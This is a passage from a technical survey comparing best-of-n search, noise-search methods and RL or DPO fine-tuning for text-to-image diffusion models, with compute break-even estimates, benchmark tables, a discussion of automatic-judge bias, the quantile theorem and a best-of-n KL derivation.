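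Setting up best-of-n also takes some work, because someone has to choose a picker and a guidance scale, but it needs far less computation. Bhatnagar's main study generated 258,048 images in about 100 A100-hours.

Building the reward may take more resources than the fine-tuning. In *Where, What, Why, and Importance* (2026), one RL run for the image generator took 24 hours on 16 A100s, or 384 GPU-hours. Training the detector that finds defects in the images took about 38 hours on 16 GPUs, or 608 GPU-hours. A search that uses the same detector to pick images needs that training too, so it doesn't affect the comparison. But when the alternative to DPO is best-of-n with a ready-made picker, preference data is an extra cost of DPO. People must be paid to compare the images, and GPU-hours don't include their pay.

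Each new base model or reward normally requires a new training run. Suppose a service handles 10,000 prompts a day and replaces its base model every 180 days, so each model serves 1.8 million prompts. Training would use less compute than best-of-16 if it took less than about 13,500 A100-hours, including failed runs. Compared with best-of-4, the limit is about 2,700 hours, enough for one Flow-GRPO run by the repository owner's figure, but little more.

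Only prompts that would otherwise need a search count towards M. If a tenth of the requests ask for particular objects and colours, and one ordinary image is enough for each of the rest, the service can run searches for only that tenth. Only 1,000 of its 10,000 daily prompts then count, and recovering 1,000 GPU-hours takes 134 days instead of 13.

The formula also compares compute without accounting for differences in image quality. In Bhatnagar's tests, people judged the best-of-16 image correct somewhat less often than the RL image overall, and much less often on prompts that specify positions. A fairer calculation would set N for each kind of prompt to the smallest number of images that matches the fine-tuned model. If four images are enough, the break-even point is 665,000 prompts per 1,000 GPU-hours of training. If no practical number is enough, there is no break-even point, and the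 developer has to decide what the extra accuracy is worth.

Finally, the formula assumes a fixed base model. For language models, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, optimized model size, training data and the number of samples together. With a fixed amount of computation per request, a model half the size can draw twice as many samples. The best choice was a much smaller model, trained on far more data than the usual rule recommends. They counted a problem as solved if any sample was correct, which assumes a perfect picker. With the pickers available for images, a small generator with many samples would probably be less attractive.

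### Waiting time, throughput and energy

M measures total compute, the GPU-seconds that all requests use together. A user notices latency, the time between sending the prompt and seeing the image. An operator also cares about throughput, the number of prompts a given set of GPUs can serve per hour.

Best-of-16 needs 28.7 GPU-seconds however the work is divided among GPUs. The user waits the full 28.7 seconds on one A100, but only about 1.8 seconds on 16 A100s, where each GPU generates and scores one image. That is hardly longer than the wait for a single image.

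Noise search can't avoid the added delay this way, because its rounds must run in sequence. The next table combines Bhatnagar's timings with the illustrative search settings used earlier. Its last two rows are estimates.

| Method | GPU-seconds per prompt | Shortest wait | GPUs needed for that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image from the fine-tuned model | 1.75 | 1.75 s | 1 |
| Best-of-16 | 28.7 | 1.8 s | 16 |
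| Zero-order noise search, 4 neighbours, 10 rounds | 72 | 18 s | 4 |
| Gradient noise search through the full sampler, 50 rounds | about 200 | about 200 s | 1 |

For the gradient search, the 50 forward runs of the sampler take nearly 90 seconds. The backward passes take even longer if they are as slow relative to forward passes as in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, which measured 17.9 milliseconds per image backward and 13.2 forward. More GPUs would let the operator serve more users at once, but each user would still wait over three minutes unless the GPUs split the work of each network pass.

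Parallel hardware hides the latency of best-of-n only while GPUs are free. Sixteen A100s can serve about 2,000 prompts an hour with best-of-16 and about 33,000 with the fine-tuned model. When more than about 2,000 requests arrive an hour, best-of-16 requests queue, and the extra computation makes users wait longer.

The picker also takes up memory. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter picker occupies 16 GB, about three times as much as the 2.5-billion-parameter network that generates the images. The 38-billion-parameter version needs 76 GB, too much for the 40 GB cards Bhatnagar used to generate images. A fine-tuned model needs no picker once deployed, but training it can require large GPUs. In the video experiments of *Diffusion-DRF*, memory use peaked at 75 GB per GPU with reward backpropagation and 68 GB with Flow-GRPO.

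Bhatnagar notes that, when serving, best-of-16 takes about 16 times the energy of generating a single image. If GPUs draw roughly the same power in training as in sampling, the energy used for training is recovered after the same number of prompts as the GPU time. Spreading the 16 images over more GPUs shortens the wait but saves no energy.

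## Search compared with preference-tuned models

The break-even counts above assume that searching and training produce images of similar quality. Singhal and colleagues compared FK steering with three publicly available fine-tuned models. Two are Wallace and colleagues' DPO versions of Stable Diffusion (SD) 1.5 and SDXL. The third is Black and colleagues' DDPO version of SD 1.4, which was rewarded for how well its images matched their prompts, as assessed by the vision-language model LLaVA.

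As in the timing comparison, these runs used ImageReward to steer four particles and pick the best one. The ImageReward and HPS scores below come from a different set of prompts than GenEval's.

| Model | Sampling | GenEval | ImageReward | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4 | One image | 0.441 | 0.234 | 0.245 |
| SD 1.4, DDPO | One image | 0.437 | 0.263 | 0.241 |
| SD 1.4 | Best-of-4 | 0.546 | 0.800 | 0.256 |
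| SD 1.4 | FK steering | 0.549 | 0.927 | 0.263 |
| SD 1.5 | One image | 0.448 | 0.187 | 0.245 |
| SD 1.5, DPO | One image | 0.467 | 0.343 | 0.255 |
| SD 1.5 | Best-of-4 | 0.524 | 0.737 | 0.265 |
| SD 1.5 | FK steering | 0.546 | 0.898 | 0.263 |
| SD 1.5, DPO | FK steering | 0.575 | 0.885 | 0.276 |
| SD 2.1 | One image | 0.510 | 0.372 | 0.253 |
| SD 2.1 | Best-of-4 | 0.617 | 0.888 | 0.263 |
| SD 2.1 | FK steering | 0.629 | 1.006 | 0.268 |
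| SDXL | One image | 0.557 | 0.871 | 0.289 |
| SDXL, DPO | One image | 0.581 | 0.859 | 0.296 |
| SDXL | Best-of-4 | 0.635 | 1.236 | 0.296 |
| SDXL | FK steering | 0.649 | 1.298 | 0.302 |
| SDXL, DPO | FK steering | 0.676 | 1.198 | 0.317 |

(The paper's running text gives GenEval scores of 0.56 and 0.65 for the two steered DPO models. The figures here come from its results table.)

Singhal and colleagues conclude that steering the base model beats fine-tuning it. On GenEval, FK steering raised SDXL's score by 0.092, compared with 0.024 for DPO, and DDPO slightly lowered the score of SD 1.4. According to the paper, steering with only two particles also beat the tuned models.

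The steered models drew four images for every one from the tuned models. Having four candidates accounts for 77% to 97% of FK steering's GenEval gain, depending on the model, even without resampling. So the experiment mostly shows that choosing among four images with ImageReward beats taking one image from a tuned model. The extra gain from resampling is hard to distinguish from chance, because a GenEval score near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.02 when one image is returned for each of the roughly 550 prompts.

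### The same table at equal compute

The conclusion reverses when the rows compared have the same number of images. On GenEval, SDXL-DPO scores 0.581 to SDXL's 0.557 with one image each, and 0.676 to 0.649 with four particles each. The DPO version of SD 1.5 also outscores its base model in both settings, and the tuned model has the higher HPS score in all four pairs. Each GenEval lead is small enough to be chance, but all four favor the tuned model.

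DPO and FK steering together raised SDXL's GenEval score by 0.118, about the sum of their separate gains (0.116). A developer who can download a good tuned model therefore has little reason to search from the base model instead. The paper has no best-of-4 results for the DPO models, so it is unclear how much of their gain from steering needed resampling.

HPS is a better measure here than ImageReward, which was used to select the images, and DPO compares more favorably on it. A single image from SDXL-DPO scores 0.296, the same as best-of-4 from SDXL. FK steering scores slightly higher at 0.302, but an appendix table lists its HPS on SDXL as 0.297 with the same ImageReward score, which would leave almost no lead over DPO. On SD 1.5, both search methods clearly beat DPO on HPS.

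None of the tuned models had been trained on ImageReward or GenEval. The DPO models learned from Pick-a-Pic, where users may well have chosen an attractive image over an accurate one. The DDPO model was trained for prompt-matching, but possibly on very few prompts. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) cites Black and colleagues' work as an example of tuning that sometimes used fewer than 50 prompts. These checkpoints are therefore weak evidence of how much RL can improve GenEval results when it trains a model for that kind of task. Flow-GRPO, which trained a newer model for that kind of task, gained far more.

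### A small steered model against a larger tuned one

The paper's claim that a steered SD 2.1, with 0.9 billion parameters, outperforms a tuned SDXL, with 2.6 billion, holds on GenEval, where the steered model scores 0.629 and the tuned model scores 0.581. With only three particles, the steered model still scores higher, at 0.599.

The small steered model followed GenEval's prompts better than SDXL-DPO, but the claim that its images also look better rests on ImageReward, the score used to steer it, where it leads by 1.006 to 0.859. On HPS, the one preference score not used for steering, it gets 0.268, below both SDXL-DPO (0.296) and plain SDXL (0.289). Its gap to plain SDXL is larger than the HPS gain from FK steering on either of the models it was applied to.

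The claim of faster sampling holds only when the steered SD 2.1 runs on two GPUs. It took 9.1 seconds on two GPUs and 17.4 on one, while SDXL took 11.5 seconds on one. Singhal and colleagues do count fewer arithmetic operations for SD 2.1, the smaller model.

### ReNO and the choice of reward

Eyring and colleagues compared ReNO, a noise search method, with a DPO-tuned SDXL. They ran ReNO for 50 rounds on SDXL-Turbo, a one-step model distilled from SDXL, to maximise a weighted sum of ImageReward, HPSv2, PickScore and CLIPScore. They tested on T2I-CompBench, whose attribute prompts describe objects with given colours, shapes and textures. They also used a separate aesthetic predictor, which does not take the prompt as input, to score how attractive the images looked.

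| Model | Colour | Shape | Texture | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.637 | 0.541 | 0.564 | 5.60 |
| SDXL, DPO | 0.679 | 0.532 | 0.651 | 5.69 |
| SDXL-Turbo with ReNO | 0.780 | 0.596 | 0.740 | 6.02 |

ReNO scores highest in every column, even though SDXL-Turbo without it scores below SDXL on colour and shape. Again, the comparison did not match compute. ReNO took about 30 seconds per image on an A100, while 50-step SDXL takes about 7, so the DPO-tuned model could have generated four images in the same time. In a separate test at SDXL's budget of 7 seconds, ReNO on the smaller SD-Turbo did significantly better than SDXL on the attribute prompts, but that test used SDXL without DPO.

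The rewards also differed, but the paper has enough data to correct roughly for this. Eyring and colleagues also ran ReNO on SD-Turbo with one reward at a time, including PickScore, which was trained on Pick-a-Pic, as the DPO model was. The next table gives each method's change from its own starting model.

| Method | Colour | Shape | Texture | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on SDXL | +0.042 | −0.009 | +0.088 | +0.08 |
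| ReNO on SD-Turbo, PickScore only | +0.083 | +0.062 | +0.055 | +0.06 |
| ReNO on SD-Turbo, ImageReward only | +0.221 | +0.166 | +0.164 | −0.04 |
| ReNO on SD-Turbo, all four rewards | +0.232 | +0.180 | +0.178 | +0.06 |

With PickScore alone, ReNO gains more than DPO on colour and shape but less on texture and aesthetics. Most of its large advantage appears only when ImageReward is added. The starting models differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the reward matters at least as much as the choice between searching and training. The same may be true of FK steering's win over the DPO models, since FK steering also used ImageReward.

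T2I-CompBench scores these attributes with a question-answering version of BLIP, a vision-language model. ImageReward is also built on BLIP, so some of its apparent strength on this benchmark could come from the shared model. Eyring and colleagues, however, regard the benchmark's scorers as unrelated to the preference rewards. They also ran ReNO with each of the four rewards left out in turn, and the omitted reward still rose for 74% to 98% of images, depending on the reward and the model.

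GenEval's object detector has no such link to BLIP, and ReNO improved those scores too, from 0.54 to 0.65 on SDXL-Turbo. HyperSDXL, another one-step model, whose developers had already included reward fine-tuning in its distillation, rose from 0.56 to the same 0.65. Its small lead therefore disappeared after the search, unlike DPO's lead under FK steering. Eyring and colleagues noticed that quite different generators reached similar scores, and suspect that the reward models set the limit.

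Eyring and colleagues also had paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compare images from about 1,000 prompts. HyperSDXL with ReNO won over 60% of comparisons with plain HyperSDXL and 54% against the much larger 8-billion-parameter version of Stable Diffusion 3, though these comparisons did not control for ReNO's extra compute. Human choices are the most independent judgement in any of these studies, but Eyring and colleagues warn that such surveys can be noisy.

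Best-of-n appears in the ReNO paper as well, under the name ImageSelect. On SD-Turbo it achieved 61% to 74% of ReNO's gain on the three attributes. It also scored higher than GORS, a fine-tuning method that came with T2I-CompBench, but GORS started from SD 2.1, which has lower scores than SD-Turbo. Measured from their own starting points, the two are close:

| Method | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
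| GORS fine-tuning on SD 2.1 | +0.154 | +0.056 | +0.137 |
| ImageSelect on SD-Turbo | +0.171 | +0.110 | +0.123 |

### DAS: the same base model and the same reward

Kim, Kim and Park (2025) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization*. Their method, DAS (diffusion alignment as sampling), combines particles with reward gradients and introduces the reward gradually. They compared it with DDPO, AlignProp and other fine-tuning methods on SD 1.5. DAS and the fine-tuning methods optimized the same reward, either an aesthetic score or PickScore, and the test prompts did not appear in training. Only the PickScore comparison included Diffusion-DPO.

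DAS scored about as well as the strongest fine-tuned models or better on the target rewards, with the clearest advantage on PickScore. The paper shows these scores only as points on a graph. Its abstract describes the rewards as "comparable or superior", a slightly weaker claim than in the introduction, which puts DAS ahead of every fine-tuned model. DAS also scored higher on preference models that neither side had optimized, so the evidence for it does not come only from the reward it was optimizing.

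Compute was again unequal. A tuned model generates one image without evaluating the reward, whereas DAS runs several particles and backpropagates the reward at every step. The method closest to DAS in the timing comparison, FK steering with gradients, took more than 20 times as long as plain sampling. The AlignProp model was not given that much time to generate and filter its own candidates.

One experiment matched a different resource, the number of scorer queries. DAS and SEIKO, which fine-tunes by backpropagation, each had 1,024 queries to an aesthetic scorer and had to learn a substitute reward from the resulting scores. The paper tried two ways of handling uncertainty in that substitute, and the methods were roughly tied on the target score: SEIKO reached 6.88 and DAS 6.77 with one, and SEIKO reached 6.51 and DAS 6.73 with the other.

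Search can also raise aesthetic scores fairly easily, because most starting noises can lead to a somewhat prettier picture. Oh, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment*, argue that particle methods such as DAS struggle when high-reward images are rare. If one starting noise in 1,000 leads to the requested layout, four particles include such a noise only 0.4% of the time. They propose searching for good starting noise before the particles begin. They report that, with the same number of reward evaluations, this method beat DAS and other search methods on prompts that specify the position or number of objects.

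ReNO's GenEval results fit this argument. On FLUX-schnell, a 12-billion-parameter model, ReNO raised counting accuracy from 0.64 to 0.79 but relative-position accuracy only from 0.18 to 0.21. Flow-GRPO raised relative-position accuracy from 0.24 to 0.99 on its own base model.

### Evidence from newer models

FLUX-schnell with ReNO averaged 0.72 on GenEval, compared with 0.68 for FLUX-dev, a slower model from the same family. This comparison is between two different generators and doesn't include a preference-tuned version of either. FK steering's results on older diffusion models may not transfer to flow models, since Lian and colleagues found that it lowered GenEval scores on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev.

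Some recent methods are hard to classify as either search or training. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) takes public pairs of flow models, from before and after RL, and uses what the tuned model learned to steer a stronger model during sampling. *HyperAlign* (2026) trains a second network that produces adapter weights for each input. Both methods require training before they can steer a model, so compute comparisons should include that training.

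### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A comparison that separates the effect of searching from the effect of training has to meet four conditions:

1. Start the search from the exact base model that the developer fine-tuned, and use the same resolution and test prompts. Tune the sampler and guidance scale equally carefully for both models.
2. Use the training reward as the picker. For a DPO model, which has no explicit reward, use a reward model fitted to the same preference data, such as PickScore for Pick-a-Pic.
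3. Give both models the same GPU time per prompt, including reward calls and backward passes. If the search draws four images, the tuned model should draw four as well and use the same picker. Report training time separately.
4. Judge the results with people, or with an automatic check that played no part in training or selection and doesn't share its data or underlying network with the reward.

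## Best-of-n compared with online reinforcement learning

Bhatnagar's study of online RL meets most of these conditions. The search uses the same base model that RL started from, with a guidance scale chosen to suit the search, and people check the images that the picker selected. GPU time is deliberately unequal because Bhatnagar wanted to find what he calls the exchange rate, the smallest n at which best-of-n from the base model is as accurate as one image from the fine-tuned model.

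The RL model is the public Flow-GRPO checkpoint of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, trained on the GenEval reward. Bhatnagar tested it on 398 new prompts that follow GenEval's sentence templates. In 258 of them, the GenEval detector can recognize the objects, but the combinations are harder, such as "a photo of three books and four bottles". The other 140 use objects the detector can't recognize, such as crowns and pretzels.

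The vision-language model from the cost comparison picks the best-of-n image, scoring each candidate by the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. Two other models judge correctness: a vision-language model that answers separate questions about each object, count, colour and position, and an object detector that was not used in the RL training, combined with GenEval's rules. An image counts as correct only if it passes both.

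Before generating any test images, Bhatnagar wrote a time-stamped plan that specified the guidance scale, the picker, the budget of 16 images and a single main comparison. The plan is in a private repository rather than a public registry, but he lists every departure from it.

| Model | Images drawn | Picker | Prompts with a correct image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | None | 41.2% |
| Base | 16 | PickScore | 46.5% |
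| Base | 16 | Vision-language model | 58.8% |
| Base | 16 | Perfect | 75.6% |
| RL | 1 | None | 68.0% |
| RL | 16 | Vision-language model | 77.8% |

In the main comparison, between the third and fifth rows, best-of-16 scored 9.3 points lower than a single RL image (95% interval 5.7 to 12.8). Drawing 32 images instead of 16 raised the base model's accuracy only to 60.3%, so with this picker it takes more than 32 base-model images to match one RL image.

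The perfect picker selects images using the judges' verdicts, so it finds a correct image whenever there is one. Nobody can run it in practice, but it shows whether a search failed because the base model drew no correct image or because the actual picker missed one. With the perfect picker, the exchange rate is 7.5 (interval 5.9 to 10.0, interpolated between whole numbers). So over all prompts, best-of-16 loses mainly because of the actual picker's errors.

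It was hard to find a better way to pick images. On the prompts with known objects, using the GenEval reward to pick from 16 images gave a correct one for 43.2% of prompts, compared with 46.0% using the vision-language model. A single image from a model trained with RL on the same reward was correct for 54.6%. Training may be less sensitive than picking to errors in single scores, because it averages the reward over many images. More complex searches that used about the same compute, including a noise search like that of Ma and colleagues, gained less than two points.

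Lettering was an exception. On 200 prompts that request written words, a text-recognition program given the requested string was good at picking the best image. Picking from 5.6 base-model images this way matched one image from a Flow-GRPO model trained with the program's score as the reward. This result rests on one automatic judge.

A picker built for the benchmark can also do much better if n is very large. Bhatnagar cites *SANA 1.5* (2025), where best-of-2048 raised an image generator's GenEval score from 0.81 to 0.96, about what Flow-GRPO reaches with one image. This required generating 2,048 images per prompt and fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model as the picker, using two million examples with GenEval-style prompts. The picker compares images two at a time in a tournament. If it answers "yes" for only one of them, that image advances. Otherwise, the winner depends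 on the picker's confidence.

### Positions account for the gap

The average exchange rate combines two very different results. Of the 398 prompts, 79 specify a position, such as one object left of another. In one of three human checks, a person looked at up to eight base images per prompt and stopped at the first correct one.

| | 319 prompts without a position | 79 prompts with a position |
|---|---|---|
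| Correct image among 1 base image | 65.8% | 26.6% |
| Correct image among 3 base images | 76.2% | 36.7% |
| Correct image among 8 base images | 85.9% | 51.9% |
| One RL image | 75.9% | 92.4% |

When a prompt doesn't specify a position, a person choosing from three base-model images can match one RL image. For prompts that do, even eight images are far too few, and no selection method could fix this because none of the eight is correct for nearly half of these prompts. The procedure somewhat favours the base model, since a labeller who occasionally accepts a wrong image has up to eight chances to do so for the base model and only one for RL. The other human checks, in which the person judged one selected image per model, showed the same pattern. RL led by 34 to 48 points on position prompts, and the base model was level or ahead on the rest.

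The number of base-model images needed to match RL overall therefore depends on what users ask for. If few prompts specify a layout, choosing carefully among a few base-model images may replace RL training. For prompts that specify counts for two kinds of object, best-of-16 even beat RL: people judged its image correct for 37% of the prompts, compared with 18% for the RL image. This may be because each of Flow-GRPO's counting prompts in training specifies a count for only one kind of object, though Bhatnagar did not test this.

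A separate analysis of Flow-GRPO, *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026), found a similar gap on 100 prompts about relations between objects. The base model produced a correct image for 16% of the prompts with one try, 48% with eight and 89% with 128. The RL model produced one for 94% with a single try. In examples where the base model almost always failed, it often fused the two objects into one scene or left one out, while the RL model separated the objects and arranged them as requested.

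Sampling fixes positions early, and RL mainly changes the early steps. Bhatnagar took 33 prompts on which RL helped a lot and switched models partway through sampling. When the RL model ran the first 8 of 40 steps and the base model finished, 89% of the gain remained, compared with 30% in the reverse order.

### Why the automatic judges disagreed

The two judges gave opposite results for best-of-16, so Bhatnagar had people label the selected base image and one RL image for every prompt, without telling them which model produced each. They labeled the best-of-16 image correct for 70.4% of prompts and the RL image correct for 75.9%, a gap of 5.5 points. A second check, with new images and a separate plan, found a gap of 6.5 points.

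The table gives the first check. It also shows how often each judge passed images that people had called correct or wrong.

| Judge | Correct images passed (best-of-16 / RL) | Wrong images passed (best-of-16 / RL) | Best-of-16 minus RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | −5.5 points |
| Detector | 78.9% / 89.7% | 13.6% / 9.4% | −10.8 points |
| Vision-language model | 95.0% / 95.0% | 34.7% / 18.8% | +0.5 points |

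These error rates are enough to reproduce the disagreement. The vision-language judge passes 0.704 × 0.950 + 0.296 × 0.347 ≈ 77% of the best-of-16 images and 0.759 × 0.950 + 0.241 × 0.188 ≈ 77% of the RL images. Its extra false passes for best-of-16 almost exactly offset the gap between the two methods.

Those false passes come from selection. A vision-language model ranked each best-of-16 image above 15 others, so any mistake in the image tends to be one that such models miss. A similar judge then misses it too. A judge that is accurate on ordinary images can therefore be unreliable on images selected this way. Bhatnagar tried a judge from another model family and one four times as large, and both passed about a third of the wrong best-of-16 images.

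The detector judge errs in the opposite direction, rejecting more of the base model's correct images than of the RL model's. Most of the difference comes from its colour check, which uses the same classifier as the reward that trained the RL model. RL may have taught the model to use colours that such a check can easily identify. But the shared classifier explains at most part of the difference, because the imbalance remained when the judge used a colour classifier trained elsewhere.

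GenEval's own code has this fault as well. On prompts with known objects, it measured gaps of 10 to 11 points where people saw 6 to 7, and the version of the reward used in training gave 16 to 17. GenEval scores therefore exaggerate RL's advantage over search, at least for this checkpoint. The evidence for the vision-language judge's error is stronger than for the detector's. Averaged over both checks, the judge understated the gap by 8.0 points (4.6 to 11.6), while the detector overstated it by 4.5 (0.6 to 8.4).

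A stronger picker might close the average gap. In the second check, people rated the choices of a 38-billion-parameter picker only 2.3 points below RL, and the interval includes zero. Some of this improvement may be luck, because the automatic judges' scores improved much less when averaged over all possible sets of 16 images. On positions, the larger picker was still 34 points behind RL.

### When both models draw many images

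A developer can also use best-of-n with the RL model, so it matters whether that model keeps its lead when both models draw n images. In Bhatnagar's data, the lead with a perfect picker shrinks from 26.8 points at n = 1 to 11.8 at n = 32. Wang and Ying (*Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, 2026) found that the lead can also persist or reverse.

They drew 128 images per prompt from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from versions of it trained by up to four RL methods, including Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT. The result depended on the task:

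- On GenEval2, a harder benchmark that combines more objects, counts, attributes and relations, the base model overtook all four RL models at large n.
- On written words, RL stayed ahead, but its lead shrank as both models approached the maximum score.
- On human preference, RL kept roughly the same lead. Here the training reward was PickScore and the test score was HPSv2.

GenEval2 uses a vision-language model to answer one question about an image for each requested element. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the right answers. The next table shows the average score of the best image. The last column shows the results for QUPO, the remedy Wang and Ying propose.

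| n | Base model | Official Flow-GRPO | QUPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.235 | 0.229 |
| 4 | 0.337 | 0.373 | 0.384 |
| 16 | 0.498 | 0.507 | 0.533 |
| 32 | 0.568 | 0.566 | 0.596 |
| 128 | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.700 |

Flow-GRPO has lost its lead by n = 32. In these runs, the same score was used to select and evaluate the images, so selection was perfect by that measure. But the reversal also appeared when one vision-language model was used for selection and a model from another family for evaluation. Stopping RL earlier did not prevent it.

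### The quantile theorem

Wang and Ying explain the three patterns through the quantiles of the reward. For a given prompt, let Q(u) be the reward that a fraction u of a model's images do not exceed, so Q(0.5) is the median and Q(0.99) marks the best 1%. Let ΔQ(u) be the RL model's quantile minus the base model's, averaged over prompts. The RL model's lead at best-of-n is then

Aₙ = ∫₀¹ ΔQ(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

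The proof uses the fact that drawing an image at random is equivalent to drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing Q(u). Since Q never decreases, the best of n images corresponds to the largest of n such draws. That largest draw is below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. At n = 1 every quantile has equal weight, and as n grows, more of the weight goes to the highest quantiles.

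Suppose that for a difficult prompt, the base model scores 0.2 on 90% of its images and 1 on the other 10%. After RL, the model scores 0.6 on 99% and 1 on the other 1%. RL has raised the lowest 90% of quantiles by 0.4, lowered those between 0.90 and 0.99 by 0.4, and left the top 1% unchanged.

| n | Weight on the top 10% of quantiles | Base model, best of n | RL model, best of n |
|---|---|---|---|
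| 1 | 10% | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 34% | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 57% | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 81% | 0.85 | 0.66 |

A single RL image is more than twice as good on average, but the base model produces an excellent image ten times as often, so its best-of-n result is better from n = 8 onward. The measured quantiles on GenEval2 follow this pattern, as RL raised most of them but lowered the top ones. On preference, RL raised the top quantiles about as much as the others.

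The theorem is an identity, so it doesn't explain why RL lowers the top quantiles, but it does show where to look for the cause. When Wang and Ying grouped the GenEval2 prompts by the number of requested elements, the losses at n = 128 were on prompts with nine or ten elements, where RL had barely changed the average image.

### QUPO: training for more than one draw

Ordinary RL maximizes the average reward of one image, which is best-of-1. Quantile Utility Policy Optimization (QUPO) instead maximizes a weighted sum of the expected best-of-k rewards,

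J = Σ k^α · Bₖ, for k = 1 to T,

where Bₖ is the expected reward of the best of k images. Wang and Ying use T = 16 and α = −0.5 for Stable Diffusion. A larger α gives more weight to large k.

QUPO changes only the advantage in training. For each k, it takes the average best reward over all sets of k images that include image i and subtracts the average over sets that exclude image i. It then sums these differences with weights k·k^α.

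In a group of four images with rewards 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, the mean is 0.55, so Flow-GRPO slightly reinforces the image with reward 0.6. For k = 2, pairs that include this image have an average best reward of 0.73, and pairs that exclude it average 0.83. Its advantage is the difference, −0.10, which is negative because the image often takes a place that the best image could have filled. The best image has an advantage of +0.43. QUPO adds these advantages for every k, so it still rewards improvement in ordinary images but gives extra credit for rare excellent ones.

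On GenEval2, QUPO kept almost all of Flow-GRPO's gain at n = 1 and stayed above the base model up to n = 128. With T = 1, which removes every term except the average reward, the same training scored 0.673, again below the base model. Training for best-of-16 alone scored well at n = 128 (0.695) but gained little for a single image (0.191).

At large n, QUPO mostly preserves what the base model could already do. On ConceptMix, another benchmark of complex prompts, QUPO scored 0.856 at n = 128 and the base model scored 0.854. For BAGEL, a model that handles both language and images, QUPO scored 0.718 at n = 64 and the base model scored 0.717. On the task used for training, QUPO's GenEval score was 0.88, compared with 0.91 for Flow-GRPO with the same training budget.

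### Does RL reach images that the base model cannot?

If training ended exactly at the tilted target, the fine-tuned model could not draw anything the base model can't, because a tilt only reweights the base model's outputs. With a reward of 1 for a correct image and 0 for a wrong one, the tilt multiplies the odds of a correct image by exp(λ) on every prompt. Bhatnagar estimates that this factor averages about 6 for the Flow-GRPO checkpoint. At that factor, a success rate of 1% on a prompt would rise to about 6%.

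The actual gains were much less uniform, and RL helped most where the base model was weakest. With a common factor of 6, the RL model would have reached an accuracy of 61.5%, but it reached 68.0%. A bias in how Bhatnagar estimates the factor explains only about a quarter of this difference.

Bhatnagar looked for prompts that the base model could not solve by giving both the base model and the RL model up to 128 tries on the difficult prompts and having a person check the doubtful cases. Of the 398 prompts, both models solved 362, only the RL model solved 20, only the base model solved 3, and neither solved 13. The number that only the base model solved rose to 5 after the labellers agreed on stricter rules for colours and counts.

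The base model then got 1,024 tries on each of the 20 prompts and solved 10. Eight of the 10 unsolved prompts combine a position with unusual colours, such as "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza".

The base model could therefore draw correct images for many of these 20 prompts, but only rarely. If a model draws a correct image once in 300 tries, 128 tries will miss it about 65% of the time. No finite number of failures can show that the base model would never draw the image, and even 1,024 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%. People also checked only the images that the automatic judges had passed, so they may have missed some successes. But 1,024 images take half an hour on an A100, so the difference between rare and impossible hardly matters to a user waiting for one picture.

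RL can make some good images more common and others rarer in the same checkpoint, so Wang and Ying's reversal, which suggests the latter, can be consistent with Bhatnagar's results. Bhatnagar's prompts use the templates on which Flow-GRPO trained, and RL made many rare layouts common on those prompts. GenEval2's prompts contain longer combinations that the training never rewarded, and the base model's occasional successes on them became less frequent after RL. Bhatnagar's data include a small example of this in the prompts with two counted kinds of object, where best-of-16 beat RL.

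### Why RL did better than the DPO checkpoints

Fine-tuning produced much larger gains in the online reinforcement learning comparisons than in the earlier ones, while the gains from search did not shrink. DPO's gain on SDXL was small enough to match by choosing the best of fewer than four base images, whereas Flow-GRPO raised its base model's score by more than 0.3. Best-of-4 added about 8 points to SDXL's GenEval score, and best-of-16 added 17.5 points in Bhatnagar's test.

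RL's lead over DPO is most likely due to the reward, because the DPO models learned people's general preferences, while Flow-GRPO trained on almost exactly what the tests measure. Online RL also corrects the model's own mistakes, which DPO can't do with a fixed set of pictures. None of these studies compares DPO and Flow-GRPO on the same base model and reward, so they can't separate the effect of the reward from that of online training. The detector's bias towards RL adds to the GenEval difference, but RL also leads on positions when people judge the pictures.

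### How far the results extend

On FLUX.1-dev, the exchange rate with a perfect picker was 6.4, and best-of-16 with the vision-language picker was 8.1 points behind RL. Both figures are close to the main result, but nobody labelled those images by hand. DiffusionNFT's checkpoint had an exchange rate of 5.2. A Flow-GRPO checkpoint trained without the KL penalty was correct for only 58.1% of prompts, no better than best-of-16, so the result also depends on the training run. Two researchers made nearly all the labels in the three human checks.

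The wording of the prompts is a larger limitation. Bhatnagar cites earlier findings that Flow-GRPO trained on GenEval generalizes poorly to complex spatial relations and is less accurate on reworded prompts. His test prompts keep the familiar templates, so the 92% accuracy on positions may not carry over to layouts users describe in their own words.

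## How far each method moves from the base model: KL budgets and evidence from language models

Raising a reward usually changes other things about the images too, and neither GPU time nor accuracy measures those changes. The usual measure is the KL divergence from the base model, which can be calculated easily for best-of-n but has to be estimated for RL. Most of what researchers know about how KL divergence relates to quality comes from language models.

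### The formula for best-of-n

Let F(x) be the fraction of the base model's images that score no higher than image x. Best-of-n returns x if any one of the n draws produces it and the other n − 1 all score lower, so its density is

n·F(x)ⁿ⁻¹·p(x).

The log ratio of the new density to the old one is log n + (n − 1) log F(x). The KL divergence is the average of this over the images that best-of-n returns. For those images, F(x) has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹ from the quantile theorem, so the average of log F(x) is

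∫₀¹ log u · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du = −1/n,

and the divergence is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

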